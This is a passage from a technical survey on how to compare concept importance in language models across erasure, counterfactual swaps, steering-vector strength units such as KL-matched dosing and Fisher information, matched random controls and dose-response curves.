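The effect per bit removed is the accuracy drop divided by this difference, with the losses measured in bits. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tested the measurement part of this idea on language models. It used LEACE to find a concept's subspace and reported how much information erasure removed about the concept and how much other information remained. Ranking concepts by their effect per bit removed is still a proposal.

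Probe accuracy can't replace loss in this calculation. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) uses accuracy and the number of classes to derive upper and lower limits on the estimated information. For coarse part of speech, where the probe is 92% accurate, the upper limit is 0.08 bits below the label entropy and the lower limit is below zero. According to the paper, such extremes are unlikely in practice, but accuracy alone can't rule them out.

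Even with losses, the score depends on the probe and the erasure method. A linear probe measures only the bits that are linearly readable. *LEACE* compared its method with SAL, another linear eraser, and found that removing part of speech with SAL raised perplexity significantly more than removing it with LEACE in every model tested. The effect per bit therefore differs between the two methods even if both remove the same linearly readable information.

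Entropy can also help identify an erasure that did too much damage. If an ideal predictor lost only the concept's label, its predictions would move by an average KL divergence of at most the label entropy. For the fine tags, the label entropy is at most 5.3 bits, or 3.7 nats. Elazar and colleagues' INLP erasure moved BERT's predictions by 7.63, while mean projection and LEACE moved them by 1.63 and 1.06 in the rerun. BERT isn't an ideal predictor and had no chance to adapt to the edit, so the excess may not all come from lost information. Still, the excess is a reason not to attribute all of INLP's damage to the loss of part of speech.

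### The statistician's correction

Statisticians have a standard way to test a factor with many levels, such as region or occupation, in a regression. A factor with $k$ levels adds $k-1$ coefficients, and even an irrelevant factor will fit some noise. The partial F statistic compares the squared error without the factor, $\text{RSS}_0$, with the squared error when the factor is included, $\text{RSS}_1$:

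$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_0 - \text{RSS}_1)/(k-1)}{\text{RSS}_1/(n-p)} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $p$ the number of coefficients in the full model. Under the usual assumptions, an irrelevant factor gives an F close to 1 on average, however many levels it has. Adjusted variance explained makes a similar allowance:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p} .$$

These formulas correct for fitting noise, but not for having more real distinctions to lose. With 100,000 tokens and 45 tags, an $R^2$ of 0.3000 becomes 0.2997, so the adjustment would barely reduce the fine tags' lead. F divides by the number of extra coefficients, but for any factor with a real effect it also grows with the sample size, so it tests whether the factor matters rather than measuring how much.

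Another weakness of the analogy with erasure is that a statistician refits the regression after dropping a factor, whereas a researcher who erases a concept usually leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The closest equivalent to noise is the damage from removing random directions, which isn't proportional to the number removed. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, removing 264 random directions reduced performance by 4.5 points and removing 585 reduced it by 37.7, so the drop per direction nearly quadrupled. Measuring a random control is therefore safer than using a formula based on $k-1$.

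Nested model comparison is the more useful idea to borrow. It measures what the finer labels add to the coarser ones. With mean projection, erasing the fine tags lowered accuracy by 21.5 points more than erasing the coarse tags when the word was visible, and by 14.4 points more when it was hidden. Erasing the coarse tags alone lowered accuracy by 7.3 and 8.4 points, respectively. LEACE gives the same pattern, so BERT's accuracy seems to depend more on distinctions within the coarse tags than on the coarse tags themselves. However, drops in accuracy need not be additive. The method also can't compare part of speech with named entities, because neither set of labels is a finer version of the other.

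### Erasing one class at a time

Another option is to split every concept into two-class concepts, as Elazar and colleagues did when they erased 11 of the coarse tags one at a time. Determiners and punctuation had the largest effects, followed by adpositions such as "of" (3.6 points) and conjunctions (2.7). Adjectives had the smallest effect (1.0), barely above the largest random control.

These concepts each have two classes but contain different amounts of information. The distinction between a class that covers 32% of tokens and the rest contains 0.90 bits, compared with 0.08 bits for a class that covers 1%. Rare classes also have little influence on overall accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues erased all the coarse tags together, accuracy on particles (such as the "to" in "to go") fell by 77.7 points, more than for any other class. Erasing only the distinction between particles and other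 words lowered overall accuracy by just 1.7 points.

To compare whole concepts, a researcher also has to combine the results for their classes. Taking the largest effect favors concepts with many classes, which have more chances to produce a large one. Adding the effects counts overlapping damage more than once. The 11 drops from erasing each tag separately add up to 25.9 points, close to the 23.7 points from erasing all the tags together, but this agreement may be a coincidence. The separate erasures ran for 60 rounds each and removed 660 directions in total, compared with 240 for the joint erasure.

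Erasing one class at a time would be more informative with LEACE, which needs to remove only one direction per class. *LEACE* (Belrose et al.) called for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

### Swapping one value for another

Unlike erasure, swapping one value for another doesn't automatically give a concept with 45 values more to lose. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of such a swap for image classifiers. If $f$ is the classifier's output and $do(C=a)$ means setting the concept to $a$ while leaving the other concepts alone, the effect is

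$$\text{CaCE}(a, b) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=a)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=b)] .$$

For a concept with more than two values, the published method takes one value as the base and averages the differences between it and the others. The choice of base can decide the result. Suppose three values give average outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average difference is 0.45 if the first value is the base, but if the second is the base, the differences cancel and the concept seems to have no effect. The published formula also divides by the number of values, although the base isn't compared with itself, so the score depends slightly on the number of classes. Dividing by the number of values minus one would fix this.

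In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) averaged the absolute effect over all pairs of values, which removes the need for a base. In the example, the pairs differ by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, so the score is 0.4. *CEBaB* proposes this score in an appendix but does not evaluate it. Its dataset contains restaurant reviews that people edited to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise. All four concepts have three values, so the dataset couldn't have tested a correction for class count.

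Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, applied a similar score to concepts with two to four values. They wrote equations linking the concepts, had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into texts, then changed one concept at a time and regenerated the text. The score adds up the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities and averages over the swaps, so it runs from 0 to 2. In one dataset, models read an interview with a nurse and predict whether the nurse will experience workplace violence:

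| Model | Gender (2 values) | Age (3 values) | Race (4 values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | **1.19** | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| T5, fine-tuned | **0.74** | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned | **1.31** | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 | **0.227** | 0.226 | 0.224 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.30 | **0.72** |
| True effect in the equations | **1.27** | 1.15 | 0.48 |

The three fine-tuned models reproduce the true order, with the two-valued concept, gender, first and the four-valued one last. This is good evidence that the score doesn't just favor concepts with more values. The equations explain gender's lead, so it need not mean that the score favors concepts with fewer values. Gender directly changes the risk of violence by 0.5 and race by only −0.2 per step, and race's influence through the nurse's department roughly cancels its direct effect.

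Swaps and erasures can also disagree. Toker and colleagues used LEACE, an erasure method, only on a dataset of medical symptoms, where a symptom can be absent. They consider erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender, where every value is a real alternative. On the medical dataset, LEACE ordered pairs of effects correctly 46% of the time, which is close to chance. The best method, which compares similar texts with different values of the concept, was correct 75% of the time. LEACE may have done poorly partly because it measures a different effect, since erasure doesn't move an activation to the concept's other value.

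Averaging over pairs doesn't remove the influence of granularity. Suppose a concept has two values whose outputs differ by 1, so its score is 1. If we split each value into two labels that the model treats identically, four of the six pairs still differ by 1 and two differ by 0, so the score falls to 0.67. One solution is to weight the pairs by how common their values are and include pairs of identical values:

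$$\sum_{c,\,c'} p_c\, p_{c'}\, |\text{CaCE}(c, c')| .$$

If the two original values are equally common, this gives 0.5 both before and after the split. However, concepts with one dominant value get low scores. If one value covers 86% of cases, two random draws match at least 74% of the time, so the score can be at most 26% of the largest effect. This version may be right for measuring how much a concept matters in ordinary text, but not how much it could matter. Neither *CEBaB* nor *LIBERTy* tests it.

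Interventions that swap one class for another are also unequal. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that changing a concept in a text also changes the wording, so the measured effect combines the two. Its suggested remedies include trying several wordings and checking that the effect is stable. This is difficult for part of speech, because replacing a noun with a determiner usually makes the sentence ungrammatical. A researcher would have to make the swap in the activations instead. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) studies language pairwise, using differences between activations for contrasts such as English and French. Extending this method to part of speech would require 66 pairs for the coarse tags and 990 for the fine ones, and the activations would have to move a different distance for each pair.

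## How can steering strengths be put on a common scale?

A steering vector changes the activation along one direction, however many classes the concept has. Its strength is therefore a single number, which seems easier to equalize across concepts than the size of an erasure. However, the ranking of concepts can change with the unit used for that number, and researchers use at least five: the raw coefficient, the length of the added vector, that length as a fraction of the activation's length, the number of standard deviations by which the edit moves a readout of the concept, and how much the edit disturbs the model's output.

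### The raw coefficient and the length of the vector

Many steering vectors come from contrastive activation addition (CAA). A researcher collects pairs of examples that differ in the concept, such as a flattering and a frank answer to the same question, and averages the differences between their activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i^+ - h_i^-) .$$

The edit adds $\alpha v$ to the activation, and papers usually report $\alpha$. Since $v$ can have any length, $\alpha$ alone doesn't determine how far the activation moves.

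The length of $v$ depends partly on how well the pairs agree, because differences that point in different directions cancel in the average, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose every difference has length 10. If they all point the same way, $v$ also has length 10, but if each makes an angle of 60° with the average, $v$ has length 5. At the same $\alpha$, the intervention is then half as large for the concept with inconsistent pairs, so a ranking of concepts at $\alpha = 1$ partly reflects how consistent their pairs are.

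In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built CAA vectors for seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and found that their lengths varied by behavior and layer. Raj therefore rescaled all the vectors in a layer to their average length, so that a given $\alpha$ moves the activation the same distance for every behavior in that layer.

Rescaling the vectors to equal length also discards information about how much each concept changes the activation. The original $v$ is the difference between two average activations, so $\alpha = 1$ moves the average example without the concept to the average example with it, and $v$ is longer for concepts that make a larger difference.

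### A fraction of the activation's length

Because activations differ in length across layers and models, Raj also divides the length of the added vector by the average activation length in that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* instead divides by the length of the particular activation, so the added vector is the same fraction of the activation's length at every token. The two methods give nearly the same values when activation lengths barely vary. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that lengths vary little in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more in Gemma.

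Wu, Zhao and Chen show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) how raw units can mislead. They steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, toward concepts such as Paris. Larger models appeared easier to steer when the raw coefficient and relative depth were fixed and steering was measured by the probability of the target's first token. But the raw vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation, depending on the model, so the same coefficient produced interventions of very different relative sizes.

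They then set the strength as a fraction of activation length, measured the target words against control words (Paris against Tokyo), and chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts before testing on another. After these corrections, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73), so the trend was no longer significant.

Wu and colleagues' breakdown doesn't fully support their conclusion that any one of the three corrections removes the trend. They tested raw and relative units with both fixed and selected settings, but used the corrected word measure in all four combinations. None had a significant trend, which suggests that correcting the measure is enough. The breakdown doesn't test whether correcting only the units would be. Correcting the units and settings as well didn't shrink the slope, which was 0.22 with raw units and fixed settings (interval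 −0.02 to 0.62) and 0.31 with both corrected. The experiment is good evidence that the original comparison was invalid, but weak evidence that steerability doesn't rise with size, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers who set a steering vector's length relative to the activation's still have to choose which layer to steer and how strongly. Wu and colleagues first applied a vector as long as the activation, two-thirds of the way through each model. From the smallest model to the largest, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed their controls. With selected settings, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, and every model did best at about 80% of its depth.

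Adding a vector one full activation length long is also a very large edit. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model with emotion vectors 33 to 59 long, while activations were about 244 to 391 long. The study rejected one activation length as a unit because it would have been about seven times any contrast in the data. In Qwen3, one activation length was about four to eight times the length of the raw concept vector, based on figures from Wu and colleagues.

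Wu and colleagues also report results by type of concept. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for people, 14.6 for cities, 8.2 for animals and 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom. They warn that equal fractions of activation length need not be equal doses in terms of how the model processes them, so these figures may not rank the concept types in a common unit. For example, later layers might hardly respond to the direction of the "freedom" vector.

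### Standard deviations of the concept's readout

Another option is to measure how far the edit moves the concept instead of the activation. Suppose a linear probe reads the concept as $w \cdot h$, and this readout has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over ordinary text. Adding $\alpha b$ changes the readout by $\alpha\, w \cdot b$, so the coefficient

$$\alpha = \frac{k\sigma}{w \cdot b}$$

moves it by $k$ standard deviations. This ties the dose to the concept's natural range. It can also extend to methods that rotate or interpolate activations, which, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* notes, have no coefficient comparable to that of an added vector.

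Steering by one standard deviation moves some concepts closer to a complete change of value than others. If a concept has two values with shares $p$ and $1-p$, and their readouts differ by a gap $g$ with little spread within each value, the standard deviation is about $g\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is half the gap when the values are equally common, but about a tenth of it when one value covers 1% of the text. The gap is a better unit for comparing complete changes of value, and setting $\alpha = 1$ with an unscaled CAA vector steers by one gap.

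Aparin and Gaintseva use a related readout, the cosine of the angle between the activation and the concept's direction. Adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of the activation. If the activation has length $r$ and starts at cosine $c$, the coefficient on a unit vector that brings it to cosine $\gamma$ is

$$\alpha = r\left(\gamma\,\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right) .$$

If $c$ starts at 0, raising it to 0.5 requires adding a vector 58% as long as the activation, which lengthens the activation by 15%. Raising it to 0.7 requires a vector 98% as long as the original activation, which lengthens the activation by 40%.

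Across seven models and four datasets, probes trained only on the activation's direction did about as well as ordinary probes, while probes trained only on its length stayed near chance. So the angle is a reasonable readout of these concepts. But edits that reach the same angle can do different amounts of general damage. At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the activation by 20% consistently gave lower perplexity than keeping its length fixed, with little change in the intended effect. Since 20% was the largest increase tested, the best increase could be larger.

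The same change in cosine can be a larger intervention for one concept than for another. In ordinary text, one concept's cosine might stay between −0.1 and 0.1 while another's ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. A shift of 0.2 would cover the first concept's whole range but only a fifth of the second's.

### Disturbance of the output

*SteerCheck* defines the dose by its consequences. It applies each vector to a bank of neutral prompts, unrelated to the behavior under study, and measures the average KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after steering. For a unit direction $v$ and coefficient $c$, this is

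$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim N}\big[D_{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{cv}(\cdot \mid x))\big] ,$$

where $N$ is the neutral bank. For every direction, the procedure searches for the $c$ that brings $\kappa$ to between 0.09 and 0.11, without using the behavior scores.

A short derivation shows how this differs from equal length. Let $\delta$ be a small change to the activation, $g_y$ the gradient of $\log p(y)$ for word $y$, and $M_y$ the matrix of its second derivatives. To second order,

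$$\log p_{h+\delta}(y) \approx \log p_h(y) + \delta \cdot g_y + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top M_y\, \delta .$$

KL divergence is the average of $\log p_h(y) - \log p_{h+\delta}(y)$ over the original predictions. The terms in $g_y$ average to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The average of $-M_y$ equals the average of $g_y g_y^\top$, a matrix $F$ called the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. With $\delta = cv$ and $F$ averaged over the neutral prompts,

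$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v .$$

If $s$ is the behavior score, its change is about $c\, v \cdot \nabla s$. Solving the previous formula for $c$ and substituting gives the effect at a fixed budget:

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v \cdot \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}} .$$

If all steering vectors have the same length, concepts are ranked by $v \cdot \nabla s$. If the vectors are instead scaled to disturb neutral text equally, a direction that disturbs it more gets a shorter vector, and concepts are ranked by $v \cdot \nabla s / \sqrt{v^\top F v}$.

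Suppose concept A has $v^\top F v = 4$ and $v \cdot \nabla s = 1$, while concept B has 0.25 and 0.4. With vectors of length 0.2, the effects of A and B are 0.20 and 0.08, but their disturbances are 0.08 and 0.005. B's disturbance reaches 0.08 when its vector has length 0.8, which raises its effect to 0.32. Suppose also that the raw CAA vectors for A and B have lengths 2 and 6, and that the activations' coordinates along the two directions have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5. In the table, A's edit stays the same and only B's changes.

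| Held equal | Length of A's edit | Length of B's edit | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient (0.1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 | **0.24** |
| Length (0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.20** | 0.08 |
| Readout (0.5 standard deviations) | 0.2 | 0.25 | **0.20** | 0.10 |
| KL divergence (0.08) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | **0.32** |

A fraction of the layer's average activation length would give the same result as equal length, because both edits are in one layer.

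Disturbance, unlike length, doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the activations. If we rewrite the activations in new coordinates and have the next layer undo the change, as in the example from Jin and colleagues, the lengths change but the model's predictions don't, so the KL divergence of a given edit stays the same. Picozzi (2026) makes this argument in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* and tests the small-step formula on 11 models. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224.

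Those edits were deliberately small. With much stronger steering, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found that KL divergence rose roughly linearly with strength for most pairs of concepts, rather than with its square, and that the slope differed between pairs. Each line is based on only three strengths, but the result is a good reason to measure the disturbance from each edit, as *SteerCheck* does, instead of extrapolating from a smaller edit.

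The formula for the effect is less reliable than the one for disturbance. In the *SteerCheck* experiments, KL divergence grew with the square of the coefficient, but the effect per unit of $\sqrt{\kappa}$ varied with the size of the edit. A ranking at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

### Carrying the measure back to earlier layers

The Fisher information is easiest to calculate at the last layer. There, the model has a vector $w_y$ for each word and calculates the word's logit as $w_y \cdot \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use the resulting geometry to steer at that layer. The Fisher information is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities:

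$$H = \sum_y p(y)\,(w_y - \bar w)(w_y - \bar w)^\top ,$$

where $\bar w$ is their weighted average. Along a unit direction $u$, $u^\top H u$ is the variance of $w_y \cdot u$ across words. If a step raises the logits of all the likely words equally, the variance is near zero and the prediction barely changes, however long the step is.

Researchers usually steer at earlier layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry the measure back with the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that describes how a small change at the earlier layer alters the final activation. A change $\delta$ becomes about $J\delta$ by the last layer, so its disturbance is

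$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(J\delta)^\top H (J\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\, \delta , \qquad G = J^\top H J .$$

$G$ is the Fisher information at the earlier layer, in a single context. We can also compute it one layer at a time, using $G_\ell = A_\ell^\top G_{\ell+1} A_\ell$, where $A_\ell$ is the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the next. Suppose two perpendicular directions both have a sensitivity of 1 at the last layer, and the map from the previous layer doubles the first and halves the second. Their sensitivities at the previous layer are then $2^2 = 4$ and $0.5^2 = 0.25$, the values for A and B above.

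Sensitivity varies far more across directions in real models, so steering vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768-dimensional activations, Wang and colleagues found that sensitivity fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective number of sensitive directions, calculated from how evenly the sensitivity is spread, was about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11.

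Wang and colleagues use $G$ to find better steering vectors. Let $q$ be the gradient of the concept's score with respect to the activation. To change the score by $\rho$ with the least disturbance, the edit should point along $G^{-1}q$ (with a correction when $G$ has no inverse), and its cost is

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2\,q^\top G^{-1} q} .$$

One test compared steering methods by changing verb forms, for example from "run" to "runs", and measuring how much each method disturbed the probabilities of all other words for the same change in verb form. On GPT-2 Small, the median disturbance from CAA was 1.4 times that from FishBack, and the median from ActAdd, which builds its vector from contrasting prompts, was 6.5 times that from FishBack. On two models with 8 billion parameters, five existing methods caused 1.8 to 3.6 times as much disturbance as FishBack in the early and middle layers. FishBack's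 advantage mostly disappeared about three-quarters of the way through these models, where sensitivity was more even.

A concept's rank therefore depends on the direction of its steering vector as well as the steering strength. If the effect grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$, a vector that causes 6.5 times as much disturbance as another for the same effect has about 2.5 times less effect at the same disturbance. This difference is larger than the gap between A and B at equal KL divergence, so a concept could rank low simply because its vector was inefficient. Ranking concepts by the minimum disturbance described above would avoid this problem, although Wang and colleagues don't use it that way, and the minimum still depends on the probe that defines the score.

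The full calculation takes a lot of compute for large models, so FishBack approximates $G$ with 50 directions on the 8-billion-parameter models. This still takes roughly 280 partial forward passes per case before steering starts. A researcher who already has the vectors and only wants to match their disturbance can do so without $G$, by running the steered model on neutral prompts and adjusting the coefficient.

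### What 960 matched interventions can distinguish

Matching interventions by size doesn't show that the effect comes from the concept. *SteerCheck* tested this by comparing a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 control directions at the same KL budget. Of these controls, 320 were uniformly random, 320 were random combinations of the eight directions of greatest variance, and 320 were made by rebuilding the concept's vector after randomly reversing some of its training pairs, which shuffles the labels.

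The concept's direction raised the behavior score, a difference in logits between two answers, by 4.23 on average.

| Control family | Spread of cosines with the concept's direction (standard deviation) | 95th percentile of effects | Controls above 4.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| High-variance | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Reversed pairs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

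The concept clearly beat the first two families, but four controls in the third kept it from meeting the study's 1% threshold. All four were close copies of the concept's direction, with a cosine above 0.8. Similar directions are common in the reversed-pairs family, where a quarter of the draws had a cosine above 0.5.

In the extreme case where all the pairs gave the same difference $d$, reversing some of them would produce a positive or negative multiple of $d$. After matching for dose, every control would be either the concept's direction or its opposite. The concept could never beat the controls that share its direction, even though its training pairs are perfectly consistent. Adding more pairs wouldn't help, because a control's alignment with the concept's direction depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average. Ranking concepts by how convincingly they beat this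 control would therefore penalize those with the most consistent pairs.

Uniformly random directions, by contrast, are weak controls, as they are for erasure, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the concept's direction. Across all 960 controls, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the concept's direction had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.7 had 91%. A ranking may therefore tolerate somewhat inaccurate directions, since they may lose little of the effect at equal disturbance. But the result comes from one behavior at one layer of one model, and it doesn't show that the model uses the chosen direction.

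The random controls also suggest that a budget of 0.1 is too large for the small-step formula's linear approximation, at least along directions that need a long vector to reach it. If effects were proportional to the dose, reversing a direction would reverse its effect, and random directions would average zero. Instead, they averaged 1.12, about a quarter of the concept's effect.

Equal disturbance doesn't put the outcomes on a common scale, either. *SteerCheck* also steered DeepSeek-V2-Lite toward French and toward less toxic language, with the same KL budget. The average effect was larger for toxicity (2.65 compared with 1.23), but the margin over the full set of controls was larger for French (2.81 compared with 0.88). The two behaviors are measured with different scores, so neither comparison can be used to determine which concept matters more.

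Matching steering strengths also cannot establish which concept a direction represents. When *SteerCheck* applied its anti-sycophancy directions to new questions, they raised the score for correcting users who were wrong, but in three of four tests they lowered the score for agreeing with users who were right. This pattern looks more like a general tendency to disagree with the user than a tendency to be accurate.

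Raj ran similar controls on four models and seven behaviors: random directions matched on length, random directions matched on disturbance, and shuffled labels. The CAA vectors did substantially better than all three. This broader test makes it unlikely that steering effects in general come from the size of the edit alone.

### Do equal budgets penalize wide concepts?

Steering a concept may change many predictions because the model uses that concept widely, which is arguably what importance means. Using a shorter vector to limit those changes could hide the importance that the ranking is supposed to measure.

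The objection is right if the budget covers the model's whole output. Suppose a concept such as grammatical number governs a share $m$ of the probability on the next word, and the edit only moves probability between singular and plural forms. Raising the plural share from 10% to 90% has a KL divergence of

$$m\left(0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right) \approx 1.76\,m .$$

The disturbance is 1.76 if every likely word is singular or plural, but 0.09 if only 5% of the probability is on such words. The same change in the concept therefore uses about twenty times as much of the budget in the first case, although neither edit has side effects.

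Wang and colleagues avoid this by excluding the concept's words and measuring the disturbance to the remaining words. *SteerCheck* avoids it by using unrelated prompts. In the example with A and B, suppose A's sensitivity of 4 came from prompts where the concept is relevant. On unrelated prompts, suppose A's sensitivity is only 1 and B's is still 0.25. With a budget of 0.08, A's vector can now have a length of 0.4, which gives an effect of 0.40. B's effect is 0.32, so A ranks ahead of B again.

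This reply works for concepts that are irrelevant to some text, but steering a model toward French changes its predictions on almost any English prompt. French still had a large effect in Qwen3-14B and passed every *SteerCheck* control, so a shared budget doesn't necessarily hide the effect of a wide concept. The budget may still lower such a concept's rank, since most of the budget for French went to the intended change.

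Very narrow concepts have the opposite problem. If steering a concept barely affects the neutral prompts, as with Hao and Linzen's edits to grammatical number on words without number, the search will keep lengthening the vector until it disrupts something else, and the concept will be steered very strongly. Capping the vector's length relative to the activation would prevent this, but a concept that reaches the cap would no longer cause the same disturbance as the others.

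The neutral prompts must also be unrelated to every concept in the ranking, which becomes harder as the list grows. Using a separate set of prompts for each concept makes this easier, but a KL divergence of 0.1 on one set may not be comparable to 0.1 on another. Researchers can check how much the choice of prompts affects the ranking by repeating it with several shared sets and reporting each vector's length alongside the KL divergence it causes.

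## What does a full dose-response curve show that one dose hides?

Even when the strengths of two interventions are measured in the same unit, testing each at one dose gives only one point on its dose-response curve. The concept with the larger effect at that dose can have the smaller effect at a higher one. Pharmacologists have the same problem when they compare drugs, and their ways of summarizing a curve also apply to steering and erasure.

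### Five ways to summarize a curve

A simple curve that rises quickly and then levels off is

$$E(d) = \frac{M d}{K + d} ,$$

where $d$ is the dose, $M$ the maximum effect and $K$ the dose that produces half of it. This is a special case of the Hill equation, which, according to *An Integrative View of Mechanisms Underlying Generalized Spike-and-Wave Epileptic Seizures*, drug responses often follow in practice. The general version raises $d$ and $K$ to a power, the Hill coefficient, and powers above 1 make the curve S-shaped.

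Suppose we measure the effect as the rise in the probability of some behavior. Concept A has a maximum effect of 0.4 and a half-maximal dose of 1, while concept B has a maximum effect of 0.9 and a half-maximal dose of 4. Bold marks the concept that ranks first.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial slope, $M/K$ (effect per unit of a very small dose) | **0.40** | 0.225 |
| Half-maximal dose, $K$ (lower means more potent) | **1** | 4 |
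| Maximum effect, $M$ (efficacy) | 0.4 | **0.9** |
| Area under the curve, doses 0 to 2 | **0.36** | 0.34 |
| Area under the curve, doses 0 to 10 | 3.0 | **4.5** |

The curves cross where

$$\frac{0.4}{1+d} = \frac{0.9}{4+d} , \qquad \text{so} \quad d = 1.4 .$$

Concept A has the larger effect below a dose of 1.4, and concept B has the larger effect above it. At a dose of 1 the effects are 0.20 for A and 0.18 for B, and at a dose of 4 they are 0.32 and 0.45. Both results are correct, but no ranking holds at every dose. Comparing the areas under the curves doesn't give a fixed ranking either, because the result depends on the largest dose included. B's area is larger only when the range extends past about 2.4.

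The half-maximal dose is easy to misread because, as *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* defines it, it is relative to each curve's own limits. Here it marks an effect of 0.2 for A but 0.45 for B. B reaches an effect of 0.2 at a dose of 1.14, only slightly more than A needs. Most of the fourfold gap in half-maximal doses therefore comes from B's higher maximum effect.

The fifth summary, relative potency, avoids this by comparing the doses that produce the same effect. B needs 1.5 times A's dose to produce an effect of 0.1, but only two-thirds of A's dose to produce 0.3. No dose of A produces 0.5. The ratio is the same at every effect level only if the curves are shifted copies of each other when dose is plotted on a logarithmic scale. For Hill curves, according to *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*, this requires equal maximum effects and equal Hill coefficients.

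Drug laboratories check that dose-response curves are parallel before they report a ratio of potencies. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, which concerns a cancer drug, analysts estimated relative potency only for samples that passed this test. A vaccine study, *Testing S. sonnei GMMA with and without Aluminium Salt-Based Adjuvants*, made comparisons only if the lines were parallel and straight. *Data-Driven Method to Estimate Nonlinear Chemical Equivalence* describes unequal slopes as the more likely case for chemicals, and any simple conversion between two such chemicals has to specify the concentration at which it holds. I expect the curves for concepts to be parallel no more often, since nothing forces their effects to level off at the same height.

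### Gradient scores measure the slope at zero

Some methods never apply a dose. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes a concept's direction $v$ and calculates how fast a class score $f$ would change if the activation began to move along it:

$$S = \nabla f(h) \cdot v = \left.\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(h + \alpha v)\right|_{\alpha = 0} .$$

This is the initial slope of the steering curve for one input, and computing it takes one backward pass instead of a whole series of steered runs. But a ranking by slope puts A ahead of B and doesn't show that their curves cross at a dose of 1.4. The ranking also depends on the unit of dose. If B's vector were twice as long, B's slope would be 0.45 and B would rank ahead of A.

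The TCAV score contains even less information about the curve, because it is only the share of a class's inputs for which $S$ is positive. A concept with a slope of 0.001 on every zebra photograph gets the same perfect score as one with a slope of 0.4. The score tests whether a concept shifts the output consistently in one direction, but it is a poor measure of the size of that shift.

### A theory of steering curves

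Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of the curve from a simplified language model. They make four main assumptions:

- Each concept is a set of words. The sets don't overlap and are equally large.
- Each context contains words from only one concept, and a word is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other.
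- The model gives each context a vector $h$, which it can choose freely, and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. It has learned the training probabilities perfectly.
- The steering vector is the average $h$ of some contexts that have the target concept minus the average of equally many that don't.

They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of words.

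Let $M(z)$ be the average log probability of word $z$ after the contexts with the concept, minus its average after those without it. The model's logits are log probabilities plus a constant, so steering with strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha M(z)$ to each word's logit, again up to a constant. The steered probability is therefore

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}} , \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar M_\alpha ,$$

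where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. That average keeps rising, because steering moves probability toward words with high $M$. Each word gains probability until the average overtakes its own $M$, and then loses it. Only the words with the highest $M$ rise forever, and only those with the lowest fall throughout.

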